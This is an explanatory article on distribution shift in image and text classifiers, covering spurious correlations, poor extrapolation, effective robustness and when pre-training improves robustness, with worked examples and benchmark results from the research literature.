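# Spurious correlations and poor extrapolation under distribution shift: when pre-training helps and how to tell

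## What goes wrong when a model meets data unlike its training data?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model meets in use. In statistics, a distribution is a rule for how often each kind of example turns up. A model's training data come from its *reference distribution*, and the data it meets later come from a *shifted distribution*. Ordinary testing doesn't measure the effect of this shift. Developers hold back a random part of their data, train the model on the rest and score it on the part they held back, so a good score predicts good results only on data of the same kind.

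A model's accuracy often falls, sometimes by a lot, on data unlike its training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In one, the task is to decide whether a microscope image of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. Standard models averaged about 93% accuracy on tissue from the hospitals in their training data and about 70% on tissue from a new hospital. The problem has persisted since 2020. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of today's large general-purpose models, includes good performance under distribution shift in its definition of reliability.

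### Two ways to fail

Two quite different faults can cause such a drop. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) illustrates both with a classifier that labels photographs as cats or dogs.

Suppose that 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and that the pattern reverses when the model is used. A classifier that labeled every indoor animal a cat and every outdoor animal a dog would be right on 90% of the training photographs but only 10% of the new ones, far worse than random guessing. A real network would probably also use features such as ears and muzzles, so its accuracy would fall less. The setting is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. Spurious features are one kind of *dataset bias*, which is any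 pattern in the training data that harms the model when the pattern no longer holds. Skewed class frequencies are another kind.

The same thing happens with text. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradicting sentences used words such as "never" and "nothing" unusually often, so a model can score well by relying on those words but then do poorly on contradictions that lack them.

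The classifier can also fail when the setting is unrelated to the animal, if all the training photographs show daylight and all the new ones show night. Training didn't determine how it should handle a dark, grainy picture, and the features it learned may depend on the lighting. No pattern has reversed in this case. Failure on inputs outside what the reference data cover is called *poor extrapolation*.

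Adding more data from the same distribution fixes neither problem. If 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors, a million more photographs with the same skew leave the indoor shortcut exactly as accurate as before. Similarly, a million more daytime photographs add no night scenes. The skewed set does contain some evidence against the shortcut, because one cat in ten is outdoors, whereas the daytime set contains no evidence about night.

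### Support, and why real shifts are mixtures

The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs that could reasonably come from it. A shift is *in-support* if every input from the shifted distribution could also have come from the reference distribution, so that only frequencies or combinations change. It is *out-of-support* if some inputs could not reasonably have come from the reference distribution. If p_ref(x) and p_shift(x) are the probabilities of an input x under the two distributions, a shift is in-support when p_ref(x) > 0 for every x with p_shift(x) > 0. The indoor–outdoor reversal is in-support, and the move from day to night is out-of-support.

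The word "reasonably" is necessary because camera noise gives almost any grid of pixels some tiny chance of appearing, so without that word nearly every shift would be in-support. Someone has to decide how improbable is too improbable, and the boundary is not sharp. If the share of cats photographed indoors rises from 90% to 99.99%, outdoor cats fall from one in ten to one in ten thousand, and a training set of a few thousand photographs will probably contain none. A shift to outdoor cats is then technically in-support, but for a model trained on that set it is effectively out-of-support.

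Real-world shifts rarely involve only extrapolation or only spurious correlations. If a model trained on photographs is given sketches, most will look like nothing in its training set, but a few may be nearly photographic. The mixture is more thorough in iWildCam, a dataset included by Koh and colleagues, in which a model trained to name the animals in pictures from automatic cameras is tested on cameras in new places. A new camera brings a new background, angle, vegetation and light, so the model must extrapolate. The mix of animals also changes. Each training camera repeatedly photographs the same few species against the same background, and Koh and colleagues suspect that models learn to expect particular species in particular places, which is a spurious feature. Their baseline's macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare and common species equal weight, was 47.0 on new pictures from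 the old cameras and 31.0 on pictures from new ones. We can't tell from this 16-point drop how much each problem contributed.

### The standard names

Researchers named kinds of shift long before anyone sorted them by support, and these names only partly match the two failures. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, stays fixed. In *label shift*, the mix of labels changes while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed.

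Label shift introduces no new kinds of picture as long as every class occurred in training. If a shelter starts taking in twice as many dogs, for example, the dogs still look the way they did before. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count covariate shift as typically in-support, but the definition alone does not guarantee that. Both versions of the example keep p(y|x) fixed, because a photograph of a cat shows a cat whether it was taken on a lawn or at night, and whatever the proportions. In the indoor–outdoor version, the probability of "cat" given only the setting changes from 0.9 to 0.1.

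Two further names start from the idea that data come from several *domains*, kinds of data set apart by source or style, such as hospitals, cameras or countries. Koh and colleagues write the training distribution as a weighted mixture of domain distributions:

P_train = Σ_d q_d^train · P_d

and the test distribution as the same kind of sum with weights q_d^test. In a *subpopulation shift*, every domain in the test data also occurs in training and only the weights differ. In *domain generalization*, training and test have no domain in common. The reversal in the cat and dog example is a subpopulation shift with four subpopulations:

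| Subpopulation | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors | 45% | 5% |
| Cats outdoors | 5% | 45% |
| Dogs indoors | 5% | 45% |
| Dogs outdoors | 45% | 5% |

The day-to-night version is domain generalization with a single training domain.

Subpopulation shifts are usually in-support, but some researchers also use the term when a subpopulation is wholly absent from training, which makes the shift out-of-support. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which every cat in the training set is indoors and the classifier must recognise one outdoors. Spurious correlation and poor extrapolation coincide here, because no training photograph contradicts the misleading link between cats and indoor settings, and an outdoor cat is a new kind of picture.

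In domain generalization, the test data nearly always lies outside the support of the training distribution, though this depends on what the domain labels record. In iWildCam, for example, each domain is one camera, and two cameras in the same stretch of forest could take very similar pictures.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a spurious feature. The indoor-means-cat classifier averages 90% on the reference data but gets every outdoor cat and every indoor dog wrong. Researchers therefore often divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For this classifier, it is 0%.

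Worst-group accuracy gives a lower bound on accuracy under some shifts, even when no shifted dataset exists. If a shift changes only the sizes of the groups, the new accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them.

Sagawa and colleagues showed how far a network's accuracy on its worst group can fall below its average accuracy. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task was to tell blond hair from dark, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. In both cases the network had fitted at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples, so they attributed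 the gap to poor generalization within the rare groups.

Worst-group accuracy is a floor on performance only while the data within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests what happens when that data changes, for example by altering the mix of species within a minority group of the Waterbirds dataset. One earlier method, PDE, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the minority group changed.

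### The test collections

Seven datasets recur in the research on this question, and three of them are test sets for models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) cite a later analysis that corrected for statistical biases in how the new images were selected and estimated a drop of only 3.6%. For their own test set, Hendrycks and colleagues collected images that ImageNet had tried to exclude, such as paintings and drawings. ImageNet's annotators had been told to accept only photographs.

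| Collection | What is in it | What changes | Set up by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs of ImageNet's classes | As little as possible; the images are somewhat harder | Recht and colleagues |
| ImageNet Sketch | About 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes | Photographs give way to sketches | Wang and colleagues |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes | Photographs give way to renditions | Hendrycks and colleagues |
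| WILDS-FMoW | Satellite images in 62 categories of building or land use, from five world regions | Training images date from before 2013, test images from 2016 on; some regions have far fewer images | Koh and colleagues |
| iWildCam | 203,029 pictures from 323 wildlife cameras, in 182 classes including "empty" | 243 cameras for training, 48 others for the main test | Koh and colleagues |
| CelebA hair colour | Celebrity faces, 162,770 of them for training, only 1,387 of those blond men | No new kind of image; the score is worst-group accuracy over hair colour and gender | Sagawa and colleagues |
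| Waterbirds | 4,795 training images of birds on pasted backgrounds, only 56 of them waterbirds on land | In the test set each kind of bird is on land and on water equally often | Sagawa and colleagues |

The groups in WILDS-FMoW are world regions and are not defined by a spurious feature. Koh and colleagues' baseline model correctly classified 55.3% of images from later years in the Americas and 32.8% of those in Africa. The dataset combines domain generalization with subpopulation shift, because a model must extrapolate to later years and also handle regions with little data.

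Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in the three ImageNet test sets, and used it to sort the test images into those in and out of ImageNet's support. It classified only 162 of the nearly 51,000 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 renditions as ImageNet pictures. It did the same for only 1,920 of the 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2, although a person can hardly tell these from the other 8,080. Those 8,080 probably differ from ImageNet in small statistical ways that a viewer wouldn't call new.

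### Starting from a pre-trained model

A common response to these problems is *pre-training*, which means training on a large general dataset before training on the task itself. The general dataset may be ImageNet or a collection of billions of captioned images. The alternative is *training from scratch*, which starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and uses only the reference data.

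Developers can use a pre-trained model in several ways. In *full fine-tuning*, they continue training on the reference data and let every weight change. In *linear probing*, they train only the final layer, so the task data can change how the model combines its features but not the features themselves. *Zero-shot use* involves no task training, but it requires a model that has learned to match pictures with text, such as OpenAI's CLIP. The user supplies descriptions like "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the better match for each picture. A zero-shot model is not trained on the skewed cat and dog photographs, so it cannot learn their skew, though it may have biases from its pre-training.

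Full fine-tuning usually gives the best accuracy on the reference distribution, but linear probing and zero-shot use are often more robust to a shift. Developers can also combine the methods, for instance by training the final layer first and then the whole network.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) ask whether fine-tuning a pre-trained model makes it more robust than a model trained from scratch that does equally well on the reference data. They study mainly full fine-tuning. Their rule of thumb is that pre-training can help with poor extrapolation but not with dataset biases. By this rule, a pre-trained cat and dog classifier may do better on the night photographs, but after fine-tuning on the skewed photographs it will rely on sofas and lawns about as much as a classifier trained from scratch.

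## How is the benefit of pre-training measured?

The rule of thumb compares models that are equally accurate on the reference data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues need this condition because pre-training usually raises accuracy on that data too. If a pre-trained classifier is more accurate on night photographs than one trained from scratch, it may handle darkness better, or it may be better at telling cats from dogs in general.

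*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted set, but it loses 14 points to the shift while the first loses only 5. To judge the second model, we need to know what score on the shifted set is normal for a model that scores 90% on the standard one.

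### Accuracy on the line

For many shifts, it is easy to predict the shifted accuracy a model would normally have from its reference accuracy. If we train many different models on the same data, plot each one's shifted accuracy against its reference accuracy, and rescale both axes, the points often lie close to a straight line. Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*, after the title of a paper that tested it on more than 3,000 models.

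Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in accuracy under the shift that the line explains. It was 0.996 for 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images of WILDS-FMoW. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. The lines generally ran below the diagonal, so models lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount.

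Changing a model's size, training settings or length of training moved it along the line, as did varying the amount of reference data from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set. More data of the same kind therefore raised accuracy on shifted data only as much as expected from the gain in reference accuracy.

### Why the axes are rescaled

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes can hold only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues therefore transformed each accuracy with the *probit* function, written Φ⁻¹. This is the inverse of Φ(z), the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. Going from 84% to 97.7% then counts as much as going from 50% to 84%, which makes sense if each point is harder to gain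 near the top.

The rescaling improves an already good fit. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that R² rose from 0.981 to 0.996 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.984 to 0.995 on ImageNet. A similar function, the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), did very slightly better on both.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple model in which the line appears. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class are normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is then Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), so its probit accuracy is the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary, in units of the noise. Now let the shift multiply the mean by α, multiply the noise by γ, and move the mean a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting these into the formula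 gives:

Φ⁻¹(acc_shift) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ref) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second is small when the inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of that direction. Pre-training can break this last condition if its data contain information about Δ. The weights may then be aligned with the shift in a helpful way, and the model can lie above the line.

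The straightness of the probit plot may still be partly coincidence. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fits the ImageNet models with two joined line segments on ordinary axes and gets an R² of 0.997, almost the same as the probit fit's. The choice of fit matters little in the middle of the data, but it matters more when a pre-trained model has higher reference accuracy than any model trained from scratch, because the prediction then requires extending the fit beyond the data.

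### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced *effective robustness*, the amount by which a model's shifted accuracy exceeds what the line predicts from its reference accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute it in two steps. They take a set of baseline models trained from scratch and choose the slope a and intercept b that minimise the squared errors in:

Φ⁻¹(Acc_shift) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ref) + b

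For any other model M, they then calculate:

ER(M) = Acc_shift(M) − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ref(M)) + b)

Suppose the fit gives a = 1 and b = −0.5, and a pre-trained model has a reference accuracy of 84%. The probit of 0.84 is 0.99. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.49, and Φ(0.49) is about 0.69, so the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 69%. If the model scores 75%, its effective robustness is about 6 points. The table adds a second pre-trained model, whose reference accuracy is 90%.

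| Invented model | Reference accuracy | Line's prediction | Shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 84% | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Pre-trained, A | 84% | 69% | 75% | 6 points |
| Pre-trained, B | 90% | 78% | 78% | 0 |

Model B has no effective robustness, yet on the shifted data it beats the model trained from scratch by 9 points and model A by 3. Zero effective robustness means that pre-training improved accuracy on the shifted data only as much as the gain in reference accuracy predicts. B is the best choice for someone who only wants the most accurate classifier under the shift.

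An intervention can also raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to pixels. These models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of whether models stay correct across neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 networks among them averaged 8.5 points less accuracy on the hardest frames than the same network with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting *relative robustness*, the difference in shifted accuracy between a model with an intervention and the same model without it.

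### The observation behind the rule

Cohen-Wang and colleagues began with 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, which they used to fit their lines, and 55 models pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. All came from PyTorch Image Models, a public library. The pre-trained models varied widely in design, training method and data. The largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on 2 billion captioned images.

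Some of the 55 pre-trained models were far above the line on ImageNet Sketch, but their highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 1.80%. Models lose more accuracy than that on ImageNet-V2, so a larger gain seemed possible. Small model size or too little training data can't easily explain this result, because the same pre-trained models, fine-tuned on the same data, helped with one shift and hardly at all with the other.

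Earlier work had also shown uneven benefits. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention that gave effective robustness on several natural shifts, but it did not always work. A network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.23. Miller and colleagues found that fine-tuned models pre-trained on ImageNet stayed on the line for WILDS-FMoW but followed a different line for iWildCam's wildlife photographs. They suggest that ImageNet teaches a network to recognise objects from many angles. This would help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

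Pre-training on ImageNet gave no effective robustness on WILDS-FMoW, even though handling images from later years probably requires some extrapolation, so a shift's novelty alone does not guarantee a benefit. On iWildCam, the baseline line fits the models trained from scratch only loosely (R² = 0.536), so a small distance from it means little.

### When the line bends or disappears

Effective robustness has no clear meaning when models' accuracies on the two distributions don't fall along a line. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. They also found that a linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when they added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, and 0.93 when the noise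 had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compares accuracy across subpopulations and finds that the relation stays curved even after probit rescaling in datasets with spurious correlations, but becomes straight in datasets without them. This is a problem for the rule of thumb, because a straight-line baseline is least trustworthy for the failure that pre-training supposedly cannot fix. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked for a strong linear relation in each experiment where they measured effective robustness, which reduces the problem for their own results but restricts the shifts they could study.

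The line can slope downward, so that the models that do best on the reference data do worst under the shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this reversal by combining spurious features with wrong labels. In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour was correlated with the label, which indicated whether the digit was less than five. They then corrupted some of the training labels and trained a small network until it fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Reference and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but shifted accuracy fell as reference accuracy rose when many were wrong.

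They repeated the experiment on satellite images, using a version of WILDS-FMoW in which the region is correlated with the label. They corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained more than 400 models. The slope was negative only for models that had memorised the wrong labels. It was positive when the labels were clean, and less clearly positive when early stopping or other limits kept the models from fitting every wrong label. All these networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, so pre-training did not prevent the reversal.

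The explanation starts from how a model memorises a wrong label. The relevant features of a mislabelled picture point to the right answer, so to fit the wrong one the model must use irrelevant details that happen to identify that picture. This does limited damage while those details keep their usual pattern. A shift can move many of them at once. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage. Let the classifier use n irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size, and let the shift push these features against the weights by an average amount γ, with random variation σ. If C is the largest score that the classifier gives any input it labels positive, and C is at most nτγ, then the shift turns such an input negative with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where:

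Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

The bound tends to grow with n, the number of irrelevant features the model uses. In simulations of the linear case, enlarging the training set while keeping the share of wrong labels fixed made the model use more of these features. Accuracy improved on the reference distribution but got worse on the shifted one.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut intact

A strong upward line could mean that spurious features do little harm in practice, or that the usual test sets don't change the harmful correlations much. In the cat and dog example, suppose that 90% of cats are indoors in training and 85% are indoors in the test set, with dogs outdoors in the same proportions. The accuracy of a classifier that looks only at the setting falls from 90% to 85%. The setting is still an excellent clue, so a model that uses it more fully will tend to do better on both sets, and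 the line will slope upward. Relying on the setting becomes a disadvantage only when its link to the animal weakens enough or reverses.

Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, show that a test is reliable if the non-causal correlation reverses in the shifted data, or if its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, extend this to necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if it is meant to test for such reliance but does not meet the conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed accuracy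 on the line.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in chest images. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Images from a second hospital that treats patients the same way will also show these tubes, so the model may score well there by relying on them. It could still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

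The ceiling of 1.80% shows that pre-training does little about whatever makes ImageNet-V2 harder. But most of ImageNet's misleading correlations probably survive in a test set collected the same way, so the result does not show that pre-trained models rely on spurious features as much as other models do. Showing that would require a test in which a known correlation has been changed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran such a test by giving ImageNet pictures a tint that correlated with the class in training but was random in the shifted data. Their baseline models still formed a strong line, which looks at odds with the theory. These models were all one network at different points in a single training run, so they probably relied on the tint to a similar degree. When baseline models share a weakness, they can form a line even under a harmful shift, and zero effective robustness then does suggest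 that a pre-trained model shares the weakness too.

### OODSelect

Even when models with higher reference accuracy tend to score much higher on a shifted test set, the trend may reverse on many of its examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built OODSelect to look for such examples. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, some from scratch and some from pre-trained weights, and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. OODSelect then searches for a subset of a chosen size S on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their reference accuracy.

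Trying every subset is impossible, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise:

corr(acc_ref, acc_subset) + λ(S − Σ weights)²

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly. The table lists the largest subsets on which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower, the researchers' threshold for a real reversal.

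| Shifted data | Task | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | Any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, other demographic groups | Toxic comment or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Tumour or not | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 5 kinds of object | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
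| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Tumour or not | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, a new wildlife camera | 10 classes of animal | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 7 kinds of object | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole shifted set but −0.60 over the 55,000 selected images. A hospital that picked the model with the best reference accuracy would choose well on average but badly for most of its images.

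To check whether the method just collects hard or mislabelled pictures, Salaudeen and colleagues built subsets from the examples that models most often got wrong. The correlation on these subsets was close to zero. Pictures that every model gets wrong can't produce a negative correlation, which requires pictures that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set.

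The choice of subsets could also have depended on quirks of the particular models used in the search. To test this, the researchers chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. In a stricter version, the two groups shared no type of network. The reversal became weaker but remained. Rank correlations, which a few extreme models cannot dominate, gave similar results, and the subsets chosen at different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance.

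These checks make it likely that the pattern is real, but they don't identify its cause. If two hospitals label borderline X-rays differently, the models that best learned the first hospital's habits will do worst on the images where the habits differ, even if they use no visual shortcut. The researchers could partly describe the X-ray subset, which had a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs (68%, against 61% overall). When they asked AI models what set the other subsets apart, the answers were inconsistent.

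### What an average can hide

Average effective robustness can mislead because it may combine a gain on some inputs with a loss on others. If a pre-trained model exceeds its predicted accuracy by 6 points on three-quarters of the shifted images and falls 6 points short on the rest, its average is 3 points, which hides the harm on the remaining quarter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also measuring effective robustness separately on images that do and do not resemble ImageNet.

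Effective robustness also changes meaning when the line slopes downward. If the line has a slope of −1 and an intercept of 1.5 on probit-scaled axes, a model with 84% reference accuracy should score about 69% under the shift, and one with 90% should score about 59%. A pre-trained model that moves from 84% to 90% along this line loses about 10 points of shifted accuracy, yet its effective robustness is still zero. Any report of effective robustness should therefore include the slope of the line, the plain shifted accuracy, and results for whatever groups the data allow.

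### Choosing a baseline

Few developers have 78 comparable models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues found that training for less time or on less data moves a model along the line, so developers can find the line with less work. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this for their artificial shifts of ImageNet by training one network and testing it at different stages from the 50th to the 85th pass through the data. For WILDS-FMoW and CelebA, they trained 100 small networks on random subsets of the reference data, as small as 25% of it for WILDS-FMoW and 5% for CelebA. This method is safe only if the resulting points form a line that reaches, or nearly reaches, the pre-trained model's reference accuracy.

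The benefit is harder to measure for a model like CLIP, which wasn't trained on the reference data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the answer can then depend on which test set is used as the reference. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when a YFCC test set was. A model tends to score lower on a reference test set from data it wasn't trained on. The line then predicts a lower shifted accuracy for that model, so even an ordinary shifted accuracy looks robust.

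Their solution is to use both reference sets and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(acc_shift) ≈ w₁ · logit(acc₁) + w₂ · logit(acc₂) + b

Effective robustness is then the distance above the plane, again in points of accuracy. Models trained on a sample of LAION, another collection of captioned images, averaged 5.96 points of effective robustness across four shifted test sets when ImageNet was the only reference, but zero with both references. Using both references also improved predictions of accuracy on ImageNet-R, raising R² from 0.216 to 0.982 across models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture of the two.

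Pre-training on LAION can still be useful, even though these zero-shot models are only about as accurate on sketches and paintings as their accuracy on the two ordinary test sets predicts. Someone choosing a model can benefit from an advantage that comes entirely from the training data. Fine-tuning on ImageNet is closer to the case that the rule of thumb covers, and when Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their LAION models this way, the models averaged 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet Sketch and only 0.5 on ImageNet-V2. The contrast that prompted the rule therefore still appears under the stricter baseline, at least for these models.

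The plane requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it can't be used for the many large models whose developers keep their data private. It also assumes that the two reference sets are close to each other compared with the shifted data. The later paper *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) instead compares adapted pre-trained models with an "oracle", a model trained on the new domain itself. This requires labelled data from that domain, but it doesn't require training a model from scratch or knowing what the pre-training data contained. The comparison measures how close a model comes to what training on the new domain would achieve, which is often what a developer wants to know.

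## Why does each failure happen, and which one can pre-training change?

Effective robustness measures how much pre-training helps under a shift, but it doesn't explain why it helps with some shifts and not others. To explain that, we need to know how ordinary training deals with spurious features and with inputs unlike any in the reference data.

When the reliable features are weak, a model uses a spurious feature because it adds information. If furniture often hides the animal's ears and muzzle, the setting helps identify the animal, and the most accurate classifier for the reference data uses it. But models also rely on spurious features even when the reliable ones are sufficient. In Waterbirds, the bird's body determines the label, yet a standard network did much worse on birds with the unusual background.

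### The preference for simple features

One explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complex ones, or instead of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of that feature. If the feature is positive for cats and negative for dogs, the boundary needs one piece. If cats and dogs alternate in five bands along the feature's range, it needs four.

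In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit stacked above a vehicle. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. The vehicles alone were enough for 95.4% accuracy, but four standard networks trained on the stacked images reached 100% using only the digits. Shuffling the vehicles between test images had no effect on the networks' accuracy, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance.

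The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive. In another dataset, the simplest feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each more complex feature allowed 100%. The networks relied only on the simplest feature and scored about 95% on test data, although they reached 100% once the researchers removed that feature. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the examples that the simplest feature misclassifies without learning the rule that covers them.

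The amount of data can change which feature a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a way to compress the labels. The best rule is the one with the smallest total of its own length and the information still needed to recover the labels from it. Suppose a rule based on the setting takes 50 bits to describe, and one based on anatomy takes 1,000 but makes no errors. If the setting is right 90% of the time, the setting rule needs about 0.47 more bits for each label, so the anatomy rule has the smaller total after about 2,000 photographs. If the setting is right 99% of the time, its rule needs only 0.08 more bits for each label, and the switch comes after nearly 12,000. In the paper's experiments on a partly artificial benchmark, networks changed features in the order this theory predicts. More data with the same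 skew can therefore weaken a network's reliance on a shortcut, because it brings more exceptions, even though the shortcut stays as accurate as before.

### Geometric skew

Models rely on spurious features even when the reliable feature is just as simple, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) designed a class of tasks that rule out the more obvious causes. The reliable feature determines the label perfectly, a linear classifier can use it, and its distribution never changes. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, and within each class it is independent of the reliable feature.

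The simplest such task has a label y of +1 or −1, a reliable feature x_inv equal to y, and a spurious feature x_sp that equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. A linear classifier computes the score w_inv·x_inv + w_sp·x_sp and predicts its sign. When it can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss gradually approaches the *max-margin* solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score with the correct sign and magnitude at least 1. In this task, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, however strong its correlation with y.

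Unlike in this task, the max-margin weights grew longer as the training set grew when Nagarajan and colleagues used features computed from MNIST, a collection of real handwritten digits. They suspect that a larger set contains more hard examples close to the boundary, but they only observed the pattern and didn't prove it.

Its effect on a skewed dataset follows in three steps:

1. The majority group, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, is much larger than the minority group, in which it disagrees.
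2. Separating the whole dataset with the reliable feature therefore takes a long weight vector, w_all, while separating only the minority takes a much shorter one, w_min. This difference in length is the *geometric skew*.
3. A classifier can use the spurious feature for the majority and a short reliable vector for the minority. The combination is shorter than w_all, so it is closer to what max-margin training looks for.

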